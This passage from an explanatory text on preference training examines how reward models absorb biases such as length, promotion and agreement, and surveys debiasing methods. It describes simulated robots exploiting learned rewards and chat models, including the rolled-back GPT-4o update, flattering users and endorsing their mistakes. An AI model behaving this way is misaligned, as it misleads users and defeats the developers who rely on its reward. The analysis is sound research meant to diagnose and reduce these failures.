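| Before training | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 16% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 59% |
| 0.1 | 18% | above 99.9% |

With the quality-only reward, promotion spreads because good answers replace poor ones. It stops at 18%, its share among the good answers, because all good answers receive the same score and training doesn't favour some over others. With the second reward, promotion keeps spreading past 18% without levelling off.

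The ceiling depends on how closely the two features occur together in the reference policy's answers. If that policy recommended a product in every good answer and in no poor one, the ceiling would be 100%. The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) would then all produce the same policy, so training on even an unbiased reward model would lead to a model that always advertises. Preference training can therefore strengthen a bias that accompanies quality even when annotators do not favour it.

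### Why DPO does not escape

The DPO loss uses the same exponential formula, so DPO leads to the same policy as training on a reward model if annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and unlimited labels cover all the answers. Annotators who give promotion one extra point therefore raise its share from 10% to 45% at β = 0.5 under either method.

In practice the labels cover only a few answers, and DPO does not sample new ones from the policy as it trains, so the choice of pairs matters a great deal. Some developers have one model write all the chosen answers and a weaker model write the rejected ones, which recreates the example of the two assistants. According to *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), such pairs can carry the two models' stylistic differences through the whole dataset, even if the first model is better.

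The size of the risk depends on how often each model uses a feature. If a formatting mark appears in 80% of chosen answers and 30% of rejected ones, independently within each pair, a program that picked the answer with the mark, and guessed when both or neither had it, would pick the chosen answer 75% of the time. Overall counts can hide the problem. Chosen answers may use the mark more often in mathematics and less often in other subjects, so the totals match even though the mark predicts which answer was chosen within each subject.

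Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested how a reward model's preferences affect the language models trained on them. They scored five answers to each of about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts with a reward model, then used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as the chosen and rejected ones for DPO. They did this with three reward models and two language models. Average answer length on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general questions, rose by 11% to 20% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and by 18% to 28% for Gemma-2-9B. Training with the 70-billion-parameter reward model lengthened answers about as much as training with the two smaller ones.

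The answers may also have improved. The benchmark uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare each answer with one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote. With labels from the reward model FsfairX, the Gemma model's win rate rose by 18 points, but by only 7 after the benchmark adjusted for length. The Llama model's rose by 18 points before the adjustment and 12 after. Much of the apparent improvement was therefore associated with length, although the judge is itself an AI model and some useful answers have to be long. Under the covariance rule, answers get longer if the reward model rewards length or if better answers are longer, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

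### When the policy leaves the training data behind

The exponential formula only changes how often a policy gives answers it could already give. A policy that learns by trial and error can also discover behaviour unlike anything in the labelled pairs, and the reward model's scores for that behaviour are guesses.

Tien and colleagues measured the consequences in 2022, using simulated robots. They generated 52,326 preferences for each of three tasks from a known reward, so they could measure success exactly without relying on the labels. They trained a reward model on these preferences, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

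| Task | Reward model's held-out accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The policies failed at their tasks while earning high learned reward. On the reaching task, the failing policy averaged 45.0 points from the learned reward, compared with 3.4 for the policy trained on the true reward. The failing robot folded its arm and spun. In the training examples, faster movement was associated with slightly better performance, so the reward model learned to give speed a small positive weight. The robot spun far faster than in any of those examples, so the small weight still produced a large reward.

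The feeding robot exploited a feature that is part of the true reward, the distance between spoon and mouth. In most training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned that moving the spoon further in that direction was always better, so the trained robot moved it towards the patient's head and even behind it. Removing irrelevant features from the reward model's input would not have prevented this error.

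Higher accuracy did not reliably help either. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the preferences, a reward model with 99.5% accuracy on validation pairs led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5%. They also tried penalising the policy for moving away from the situations in the training data, but performance became even worse because the policy exploited the penalty too.

These success rates do not carry over to chat models. The robots' reward models were small neural networks, and their policies learned the tasks from scratch, whereas a chat model starts from a reference policy that already writes sensible answers. But the experiment does show that a held-out accuracy of 97% guarantees little once a policy is trained to maximize the reward.

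### Sycophancy after preference training

Whether training makes a chat model more sycophantic depends on whether answers that agree with the user tend to score higher than answers that correct the user. Shapira and colleagues tested this on factual questions. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user doubted the model's first answer and asked if it was sure. They had a language model write 128 answers to each prompt, 64 under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate, then scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

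The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The share was similar for reward models from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

Shapira and colleagues then applied best-of-N to a different language model. As N grew, the selected answers endorsed the user's mistake more often on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the other prompts. The reward gap measured on one model's answers thus predicted the direction of the change in another's.

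These reward models scored correction higher on most prompts, so they often pushed towards the truth. In a separate comparison, however, a language model agreed with users' mistakes more often after reinforcement learning than before. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and sycophancy can have other sources. Lamparth and colleagues cite a finding that further training on warm conversations, without any preference labels, increased models' agreement with false beliefs by about 40%.

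The scores may also partly reflect style. An answer written to support the user tends to sound more encouraging, and Shapira and colleagues did not adjust for length or tone, so part of the measured gap could reflect a preference for encouragement rather than agreement. A policy trained on these scores could still become more sycophantic, because the covariance rule applies whether the reward model rewards agreement itself or something that accompanies it.

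Training on the reward affects some prompts more than others. If a model gives the right answer almost every time, whatever the user believes, training has few answers that agree with a mistaken user to promote. Shapira and colleagues show that the change in the agreement rate is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the rate before training, so the change is largest when p is near one half.

The average score gap can mislead a developer who plans to train strongly. It determines the direction of change when training is weak, but the highest-scoring answers matter more as training becomes stronger. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with a user's mistake, the other half correct it, and every correction scores 0. Of the agreeing answers, 90% are plausible and beat a correction 60% of the time, so they score 0.41. The other 10% are absurd and win only 0.5% of the time, so they score −5.3.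 On average, the agreeing answers score 0.16 points below the corrections, even though most of them score higher.

Very weak training slightly reduces agreement, mainly because the absurd answers disappear. Stronger training favours plausible answers and raises agreement to 57% at β = 1 and 67% at β = 0.5, although a developer who compared only the averages would have expected it to fall.

### The GPT-4o rollback

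In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days later because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

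The covariance rule makes this explanation plausible. When a developer combines several reward signals in a weighted sum, the covariance between agreement and the total reward is the weighted sum of agreement's covariances with each signal. Suppose, for illustration, that agreement has a covariance of −0.03 with the primary signal and +0.05 with the ratings. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, its covariance with the total reward is −0.014, so training reduces agreement. With weights of 0.5 each, the covariance is +0.01 and training increases agreement, although neither signal has changed.

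Thumbs ratings differ from pairwise labels because the user rates one answer without seeing an alternative. Many users never rate anything, so the ratings also depend on who responds and what they asked. But like a preference label, a thumbs-up does not record whether the user liked the answer for being right or for being agreeable. The rater has usually written the prompt too. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that this makes feedback more sycophantic, because a rater who believes a mistake in the prompt will tend to favour answers that repeat it.

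OpenAI's account is an early assessment by the company responsible, and it doesn't compare results from training the model with and without the ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI had also seen ChatGPT's memory of past conversations worsen sycophancy in some cases, so the incident cannot show how much of the shift came from the ratings. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

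The tests before the release had the same weakness as held-out accuracy. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between answers and how they used it. These users seemed to like the model, as one would expect if its training had rewarded what users like. OpenAI's other evaluations of the model's behaviour also generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because users had responded well, and it later called that decision wrong.

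## Can the bias be removed from the reward without new labels?

OpenAI corrected GPT-4o's sycophancy only after the model had reached users. A developer who finds a bias earlier can try to correct the reward before training a policy on it. New labels are slow and expensive to collect, so many methods use only existing labels.

The existing labels alone can't separate quality from bias. In the example of the two assistants, the weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) fit every label equally well, so a method that produces (2, 0) must rely on an assumption that doesn't come from the labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues, for example, assumed which answer would win in the pairs they added. Each correction below relies on a different assumption and works only as far as that assumption holds.

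### Subtracting a measured feature

The simplest correction is a length penalty:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − α · length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, and Shinoda and colleagues both used a length penalty of α = 0.001 per character as a baseline, which subtracts 1 point for every 1,000 characters in an answer. The developer has to choose α, and a value that suits one reward model may be too large or too small for another. *ODIN* (2024) adds that the relation between reward and length keeps changing as a policy trains, so a fixed penalty cannot cancel it throughout training.

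Huang and colleagues estimate the length correction from the reward model's scores. They score a large batch of answers, then fit a smooth curve that gives the typical score at each length. If answers of 1,000 characters typically score 2.0 and answers of 2,000 characters score 3.1, they subtract 1.1 points from the longer answer's score before comparing the two. This needs no training, and they corrected 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models, the average score on RewardBench rose by 3.11 points. They also used corrected scores to choose training pairs for DPO, and the resulting policies had higher length-adjusted win rates in all four combinations of language model and reward model tested.

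The curve shows that longer answers score higher, but not why. Huang and colleagues treat the whole increase as bias. They assume that average true quality is the same at every length, which is false if longer answers contain more useful detail.

An example shows the drawback of subtracting a fitted length trend from the reward. Suppose the differences in quality and length between paired answers, Δq and Δs, are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation 0.6. One reward model measures quality perfectly, so its score gap is Δq. Another gives length the same weight as quality, so its gap is Δq + Δs. A line fitted to score against length has a slope of 0.6 for the first model and 1.6 for the second. Subtracting the line leaves the same gap in both cases, Δq − 0.6·Δs. The table shows how often each reward picks the better answer, first in pairs like these and then in pairs where length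 is no longer related to quality.

| Score gap | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Δq (unbiased) | 100% | 100% |
| Δq + Δs (biased) | 85% | 75% |
| Either one after the correction | 80% | 83% |

The correction damages the unbiased model because it removes the part of quality that length predicts. It also makes the biased model slightly worse as long as length still predicts quality, but helps it once length stops doing so, for example when a policy learns to pad its answers. A developer who sees only scores and lengths cannot tell which of the two models they started with.

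Developers also use subtraction to evaluate finished models. AlpacaEval's AI judge tends to prefer long answers, and *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects for this. It fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the prompt, the model and the difference in length, then uses the fit to estimate a win rate without the effect of length (*RainbowPO*, 2024). This raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval's leaderboard and Chatbot Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98, but the correction is incomplete. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% by telling it to write shorter or longer answers.

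Other methods make the subtraction inside the reward model. Fein and colleagues used a linear probe to find a direction in the model's internal representation that tracks a feature, then removed that direction's contribution to the score. A probe may not work on answers unlike those used to fit it. On RewardBench 2, the correction raised one model's correlation between reward and length from 0.37 to 0.44 and made no significant difference to two others. Shinoda and colleagues instead adjusted selected neurons, which let them treat five biases together. They searched 16,807 combinations of settings to decide how many neurons to adjust for each bias.

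### Splitting the reward into parts

Another approach trains a separate part of the reward model to capture the bias, then discards that part. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained two models together on the same labels. The main model had 7 billion parameters. The other had 560 million, learned faster and received text with random noise added, so it could pick up little beyond simple patterns such as length. The two outputs were combined to predict the annotators' choices, but only the main model supplied the reward for training the policy. The method assumes that the small model learns only the bias. If it also learned easily recognised signs of quality, discarding it would have removed those from the reward too.

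*ODIN* splits the reward more explicitly. Its reward model has two outputs, r_Q for quality and r_L for length, and the Bradley–Terry loss applies to their sum. An added term in the loss is

|corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length)

where corr is the correlation across a batch of answers. Making this term small pushes r_L to follow length and r_Q to have no correlation with it. The developer then trains the policy on r_Q alone.

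This removed almost all of the correlation between reward and length. Policies trained on r_Q also won more comparisons against the starting model than other policies whose answers were equally long, including policies trained with a length penalty, although the researchers had the resources for fewer runs with that method. They relied mainly on AI judges, and compared policies at equal length because those judges favour long answers. Increasing the KL penalty kept answers short, but it also kept the policy close to its starting point and lowered its win score.

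In the example above, *ODIN* leads to the same reward as subtraction. Its two outputs, r_Q and r_L, should add up to quality. If r_L is a multiple of length, r_Q can be uncorrelated with length only if r_L equals 0.6 points per unit of length, which leaves Δq − 0.6·Δs. Discarding r_L then removes the useful detail along with any bias.

The split also needs a feature that a program can measure. *ODIN* cites a proof that unsupervised learning cannot separate a representation into meaningful parts without built-in assumptions. For supervision, it counts tokens, the words and word fragments a language model processes. No such count exists for flattery, and a list of product names would catch only some kinds of promotion.

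### Borrowing answers from other prompts

Liu and colleagues designed RRM for features that nobody has listed. It reuses answers from the dataset under prompts they weren't written for. Under the budgeting question, for example, RRM adds pairs that set a budgeting answer against an answer about cooking pasta, and labels the budgeting answer the winner even if the annotator had originally rejected it. It also adds pairs of two off-topic answers and labels them ties. No annotator sees these pairs, because the labels follow from the rule.

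With these pairs added, a reward model can no longer do well by counting words. A long, well-formatted answer about pasta loses to any answer about budgeting and does no better than a short, plain answer about another subject.

Liu and colleagues tested RRM on a reward model that reads both answers together and predicts the winner. RRM raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. They then used the ordinary and corrected models to choose separate sets of training pairs for DPO. The policy trained on the corrected model's pairs scored 8.31 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 7.27 for the other policy. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 52.5%, compared with 33.5%. These 2024 gains are among the larger ones that any of these methods has produced in a trained policy.

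They also prove that training on the enlarged dataset removes the influence of artifacts, the features that don't depend on the prompt. Lamparth and colleagues note that this guarantee holds only if the causal diagram behind it is right and answers written for other prompts should lose the comparison.

The guarantee could fail in the example of the two assistants. A tie between a promotional and a plain off-topic answer means that promotion adds no reward to off-topic answers. If promotion has the same weight everywhere, that weight must be zero, and the original labels then give quality its full 2 points. But a neural network could also learn that promotion counts only in answers that address the prompt. It would fit all the labels, including the ties, and still reward promotion in the answers a policy is likely to give. The rule can also remove too much. Clear writing is recognisable whatever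 the prompt, so a clear off-topic answer ties with a muddled one, and clarity is labelled as an artifact.

### Learning which factors are causal

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, an attempt to separate quality from bias inside the reward model without a list of features or a rule about topics. CausalRM turns the model's internal representation of an answer into two sets of numbers. Only the "causal" set determines the reward. The "non-causal" set is meant to hold everything else, such as length and flattery.

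Several pressures during training shape the two sets:

- The causal set has to predict the annotators' choices while carrying as little information as possible.
- Together, the sets have to be good enough to reconstruct the original representation, so the model cannot simply discard information.
- An extra output, called an adversary, tries to predict the choices from the non-causal set. Training improves the adversary but changes the representation in the opposite direction, so that the non-causal set becomes useless for prediction.

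Yang and colleagues compared CausalRM with an ordinary reward model and two other methods on mathematics and dialogue, and CausalRM had the highest average accuracy on both. On new benchmarks it reached 85.6% in mathematics and 62.3% in dialogue, against 83.0% and 60.7% for the best alternative. A policy trained on CausalRM's reward solved 74.0% of test problems from the same source as the training data, compared with 67.8% for one trained on the ordinary reward. In dialogue, an AI judge preferred the CausalRM policy's answers in 54.8% of comparisons and the ordinary policy's in 12.1%, with ties in the rest. CausalRM's average score also hardly changed with the length of a mathematical solution, whereas the other models gave lower scores to long solutions.

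Training separates causal from non-causal features by pushing whatever predicts the annotators' choices out of the non-causal set. For the two assistants, promotion predicts the winner just as well as quality does, so the adversary's task would not lead training to put them in different sets.

One experiment suggests that the method can do better than this argument implies. Yang and colleagues added the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones in HH-RLHF, so the opening alone could predict 80% of the labels. They tested the reward models on pairs in which chosen and rejected answers were equally likely to have the opening.

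| Reward model | Accuracy | Change from training on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.2% | −11.4 points |
| InfoRM | 66.8% | −4.0 points |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | −1.7 points |

CausalRM's rewards depended little on an opening phrase that predicted the training labels well. InfoRM limits how much information the representation can carry but does not split it in two, so this limit may explain much of the improvement. A fixed opening phrase is also much easier to separate from an answer's content than flattery or a product recommendation, which is part of the advice.

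### When a correction moves the bias

A correction can make the reward depend less on one bias feature, but a policy trained on the corrected reward may shift towards another without giving better answers. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. They classify corrections by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward.

| True quality of the answers | Other bias features unchanged | Another bias feature changes |
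|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

By the covariance rule, a bonus for length also changes every feature that correlates with length among the policy's answers, and removing the bonus reverses those changes. If the policy's shorter answers tend to sound more certain, removing the bonus makes its answers sound more certain, even though the reward model still scores certainty the same way.

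The same correction can have different effects under different reference policies. Suppose a reward model scores answers by quality plus length, and the correction removes the length bonus completely. Let quality, length and expressed confidence be normally distributed among the reference policy's answers, each with variance 1, and let β = 1. Removing the length bonus then lowers each feature's average by its covariance with length. The four reference policies below differ only in these covariances.

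| Covariance of length with quality | Covariance of length with confidence | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | Successful correction |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the test set can be identical in all four rows. The difference lies in the answers of the policy the developer is about to train, so no score calculated from that test set can show which row applies.

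In the last two rows, quality falls even though the corrected reward is exactly quality, because the length bonus had been pulling the policy towards longer answers, which were also better. The developer could make up this loss by lowering β, which trains the policy harder on the corrected reward. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish this loss from the loss caused by a correction that removes something valuable from the reward, such as credit for useful detail. Training harder does not generally repair that kind of loss.

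### What a fixed test set can certify

Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For any fixed test set, reward model and correction, there are four reference policies that each lead to a different outcome: a successful correction, a contaminated success, a substitution or an overcorrection. Every score on the test set is the same under all four. These scores include accuracy, win rates, the correlation between reward and length, and any combination of these. The result holds even if the exact quality of every answer in the test set is known.

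The theorem limits what developers can prove from test scores, but it does not prove that corrections fail. In the first row of the example, the correction works, but a developer with only test scores cannot prove it. The theorem also does not show how often each outcome occurs, since Lamparth and colleagues constructed the four reference policies as illustrations. Nor does it apply to tests of trained policies. The better answers that Liu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues obtained after policy training are therefore still evidence for RRM and CausalRM, to the extent that the judges in those tests measured quality.

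A developer can test a correction by training one policy on the original reward and one on the corrected reward, then comparing the average true quality of their answers and the average level of each bias feature. A companion theorem shows that these averages are enough to identify the outcome. But the developer needs a list of bias features and a standard of quality from outside the labels, and a feature missing from the list can change unnoticed.

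Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction with best-of-N or a short training run, starting from at least two reference policies. They ask developers to report correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy, along with any change in the overall size of the scores, since scaling up all the scores has the same effect on the policy as lowering β.

### Shorter answers, more confidence

To see whether substitution happens in ordinary training, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on UltraFeedback prompts. The reward was the score from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They repeated the training four times at each penalty level.

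| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The last row gives the chance that the model states more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that its confidence does not help tell right answers from wrong ones. TriviaQA asks factual questions that the model answers in its own words. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have missed the decline.

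Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged, which suggests that the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the drop in accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages expressions of doubt because they take extra words. Accuracy may have fallen more directly, for example because the model had less room to work out an answer, and the averages do not distinguish between these explanations. The experiment also used only one small model, one reward model and a penalty whose size the researchers chose by hand. It shows that substitution can happen in standard training, but a smaller or better-fitted penalty might do less harm.

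Length may also be linked to flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts whose posters the community had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour endorsement, although the training experiment found no significant change in sycophancy.

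They also retested Huang and colleagues' calibration on five reward models, using best-of-N to select answers. Across all AlpacaEval answers, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the four newer reward models now favoured shorter answers. Three of those four correlated more strongly with length than before the correction. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five models favoured longer answers after the correction. Using a single curve for all prompts probably contributes to these results. Some questions need longer answers than others, so the curve mixes differences between questions with differences between answers.

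The effect on the selected answers was mixed. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval fell for two reward models and rose for two others, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points for one. Fein and colleagues' linear probes did better in the same retest and improved results for four of the five reward models.

### What published corrections report

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. None reported enough to establish a successful correction by the survey's criteria. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. For two of those five, the calibration and the linear probes, the fall appeared only in the retest. Another 12 reported better answers from trained policies but did not measure whether other bias features had changed. The remaining 13 did not measure how the correction affected the quality of a policy's answers.

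These counts depend on a demanding standard that most of the researchers could not have known about. Missing measurements do not mean that a correction failed, and the 12 with better answers may include real successes. Missing measurements are most worrying for corrections that shorten answers, since these are the most likely to discourage expressions of doubt, and none of the 30 works measured how confident the trained policy's answers sounded.

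## Can a different kind of feedback separate quality from bias?

The corrections so far all reuse labels that annotators gave to ordinary pairs of answers. A developer with a budget for new feedback can design the pairs more carefully or ask annotators for more than which answer they prefer. For some tasks, a program can judge the answers instead of annotators.

### Asking about one feature at a time

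Researchers test finished reward models with controlled pairs, which differ in one feature and little else. Developers can also collect such pairs as training data. For the budgeting question, an editor deletes the recommendation from the good answer that recommends the maker's app, and annotators choose between the two versions. Since the advice is the same in both, their choices depend only on b, the weight of promotion. Annotators who are indifferent to the recommendation pick the promotional version 50% of the time, which gives b = 0, while annotators who are swayed by it pick that version 73% of the time, which gives b = 1. In either case, a then follows from a + b = 2, which came from the original pairs.

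This also lets the developer measure how much annotators reward the feature and subtract that amount, whereas the developer had to choose the size of the length penalty by hand.

Small biases take many choices to measure. When the win rate is near 50%, the standard error of b is about 2/√n, where n is the number of independent choices. With 400 choices the standard error is 0.1, so a developer can barely detect a bias of 0.2 points, which is equivalent to a win rate of 55%. Measuring a bias of 0.05 points equally well takes about 6,400 choices. The developer also has to repeat this for each feature, and perhaps for each type of prompt, because a recommendation may be welcome in one conversation and unwelcome in another.

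Isolating a feature can also change how people react to it. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggested this as one reason people disliked jargon in controlled pairs even though annotators had slightly favoured it in ordinary pairs. If so, the weight measured in controlled pairs would not be the one that influenced the original labels. Even with an accurate weight, the developer must still decide whether promotion is part of quality.

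### Declaring a tie

If the developer has already decided that a feature is not part of quality, nobody needs to compare the two versions. The developer can declare them equally good and pick the winner at random. Averaged over both possible winners, the loss on such a tie is

−½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

where m is the difference between the two scores. The loss is 0.69 when m = 0 and 1.13 when m is 2 or −2. Because the answers differ only in the bias feature, m is b times that difference, and training can reduce the loss only by moving b towards zero.

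For the two assistants, ties solve the original problem. The ordinary pairs give a + b = 2 and the ties give b = 0, so a = 2. The missing information comes from the developer's claim that promotion adds no quality, not from the annotators.

When the ordinary pairs favour a nonzero b, adding ties moves b closer to zero. In the simplified version of DPO described earlier, the formula for the bias weight had 1 − ρ² in its denominator, where ρ is the correlation between quality and the bias feature. Suppose the developer adds k ties for every ordinary pair, with the same average squared difference in the bias feature. The denominator becomes 1 + k − ρ², while the numerator stays the same because random labels favour neither version. The table shows how much of the original bias weight remains.

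| Correlation ρ | One tie per ten ordinary pairs | One tie per ordinary pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 86% | 39% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 16% |
| 0.99 | 17% | 2% |

Ties work best when quality and the feature are strongly correlated, because ordinary pairs then contain little information about how much each contributes to the preference, and a few ties can determine this. They work less well when annotators clearly reward the feature in varied pairs. *Style-Debiased DPO* therefore labels every tie against the existing bias instead of at random, and weights these labels enough to cancel the average style difference at the start of training.

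Random labels are safe only if the answers are equally good. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) randomly swapped the chosen and rejected answers in some ordinary HH-RLHF pairs. With 30% of the labels swapped, the correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 to 0.29. If an edit accidentally makes an answer worse, a random label on that pair also teaches the reward model to ignore an aspect of quality.

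### Selecting the most useful ties

A tie has no effect if the model already scores both answers equally. Otherwise it pushes the score difference m toward zero with strength ½·tanh(m/2), which is 0.23 at m = 1 and close to its maximum of 0.5 at m = 4. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya and colleagues, October 2026) uses this fact to choose ties. It trains a model on ordinary pairs, finds the ties on which that model's two scores differ most, and trains a new model on the ordinary pairs plus those ties.

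They tested the method with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on two tasks, each with 5,000 ordinary pairs and 2,000 possible ties. In the hotel task, as in their earlier experiment, the model had to recommend the better of two hotels. Seven irrelevant details, such as the floor number and the size of the lobby, usually looked more appealing when the hotel was better. To make a tie, they replaced all seven details with those of another hotel. In the emoji task, the safe answer always won and usually contained more blue diamonds than the unsafe one. The ties compared a safe answer with the same answer without diamonds.

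| Ties added | Hotels, correlation reversed | Hotels, correlation removed | Emojis, correlation removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 73.4% | 71.1% |
| 500 at random | 74.6% | 85.7% | 77.5% |
| 500 selected | 92.1% | 92.9% | 81.3% |
| All 2,000 | 95.3% | 95.8% | 84.0% |

With the emoji correlation reversed, 500 selected ties gave 68.4% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for 500 random ones. Using all 2,000 ties lowered accuracy on emoji pairs like those in training from 96.1% to 92.6%, because the model stopped relying on the emoji correlation, which still held there. Accuracy on ordinary hotel pairs stayed near 98%. The larger Qwen3-4B also did better with selected ties, scoring 62.6% with 500 of them and 27.2% with 500 random ones in a single run on the reversed hotel task.

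Training a new model worked better than continuing to train the existing hotel model. When Moya and colleagues did the latter with all 2,000 ties, the model's accuracy on reversed pairs reached only 80.2%. The average squared difference between its scores for equally good hotels rose from 27.4 to 32.8, compared with 0.5 for the new model. The gain in accuracy therefore did not show that the model had stopped using the irrelevant details.

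Ties are easy to create in both tasks. Deleting a diamond doesn't change the answer's wording, but removing flattery or shortening an explanation may change its quality. The developer also has to know which feature to edit. RRM's ties between off-topic answers don't require that knowledge, but those answers usually differ in content too, so Moya and colleagues' theory does not cover them.

### Asking annotators for reasons

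Annotators who explain their choices in writing can name the feature that mattered, even if the developer didn't list it in advance. An annotator might write that they preferred one budgeting answer "because the method works with an irregular income". Hwang and colleagues built ReCouPLe to use such reasons when training robots.

ReCouPLe represents both the robot's behaviour and the written reason as vectors. It splits the behaviour's vector into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder, and both contribute to the reward. Training makes the first part predict the annotator's choice and, in the stricter version, makes the remainder contribute equally to both options. If the reason is "the cube is larger", the difference in reward should therefore come from the "larger" direction and not from colour.

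In simulated tasks, a robot arm had to pick up, push, pull or place the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in picking and pulling tasks and always blue in pushing and placing tasks. The researchers then swapped the colours. The table compares the average accuracy of an ordinary reward model trained on several tasks at once with that of the stricter version of ReCouPLe.

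| Test with colours swapped | Ordinary model | ReCouPLe |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, numerical description of the scene | 71.0% | 88.0% |
| Four tasks, numerical description of the scene | 86.4% | 87.8% |
| Two tasks, images | 42.0% | 84.7% |
| Four tasks, images | 70.5% | 98.5% |

The reasons helped most with images, where colour is conspicuous and size is harder to measure. They added little with numerical descriptions and four tasks. How the model used the reasons also mattered, since a simpler method that predicted the reason as an additional score reached 88.9% on the four image tasks.

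Much of the benefit remained when only a quarter of the pairs had reasons. In that experiment, ReCouPLe reached 78.3% accuracy on the picking task with colours swapped, compared with 54.0% for a model trained on that task without reasons. Increasing the number of choices per task from 200 to 2,000 barely improved the ordinary models, but it raised ReCouPLe's accuracy on picking to 91.3%.

The variety of tasks probably contributed to this result. The vector for "larger" is fixed, but the model has to learn which behaviours to associate with it. If every larger cube were red, the model could associate the vector with redness and still fully satisfy the training objective. Because the larger cube was red in some tasks and blue in others, redness could not explain all the choices that shared this reason. The same problem could arise with text. If every accurate answer is also long, the reason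 "it is more accurate" could teach a model to reward length.

The reasons in these experiments were also unusually reliable, because a program wrote them. In the cube tasks, "the cube is larger" was always the true explanation. In a second set of tasks, the program picked the reason at random, favouring the parts of the true reward that had contributed most to the choice. There, the stricter version of ReCouPLe reached 66.3% on a new task, against 54.7% for an ordinary model trained without reasons. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that people's reasons may be noisy or expensive to collect.

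### Do people know why they chose?

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one experiment, people examined four identical pairs of stockings. According to Wu, they preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. They explained their choices by differences that did not exist, and none mentioned position. When asked directly, virtually all denied that position had influenced them, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare.

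Wu tested preference annotators in a similar way. Fifty online participants each judged 20 pairs of HH-RLHF answers. Four times per participant, the page asking for a reason presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants objected in only 9% of these 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

One participant chose an answer that connected the name "morning star" with the planet Venus. The page then displayed a different answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". A reward model trained on that explanation would learn to reward the factual error.

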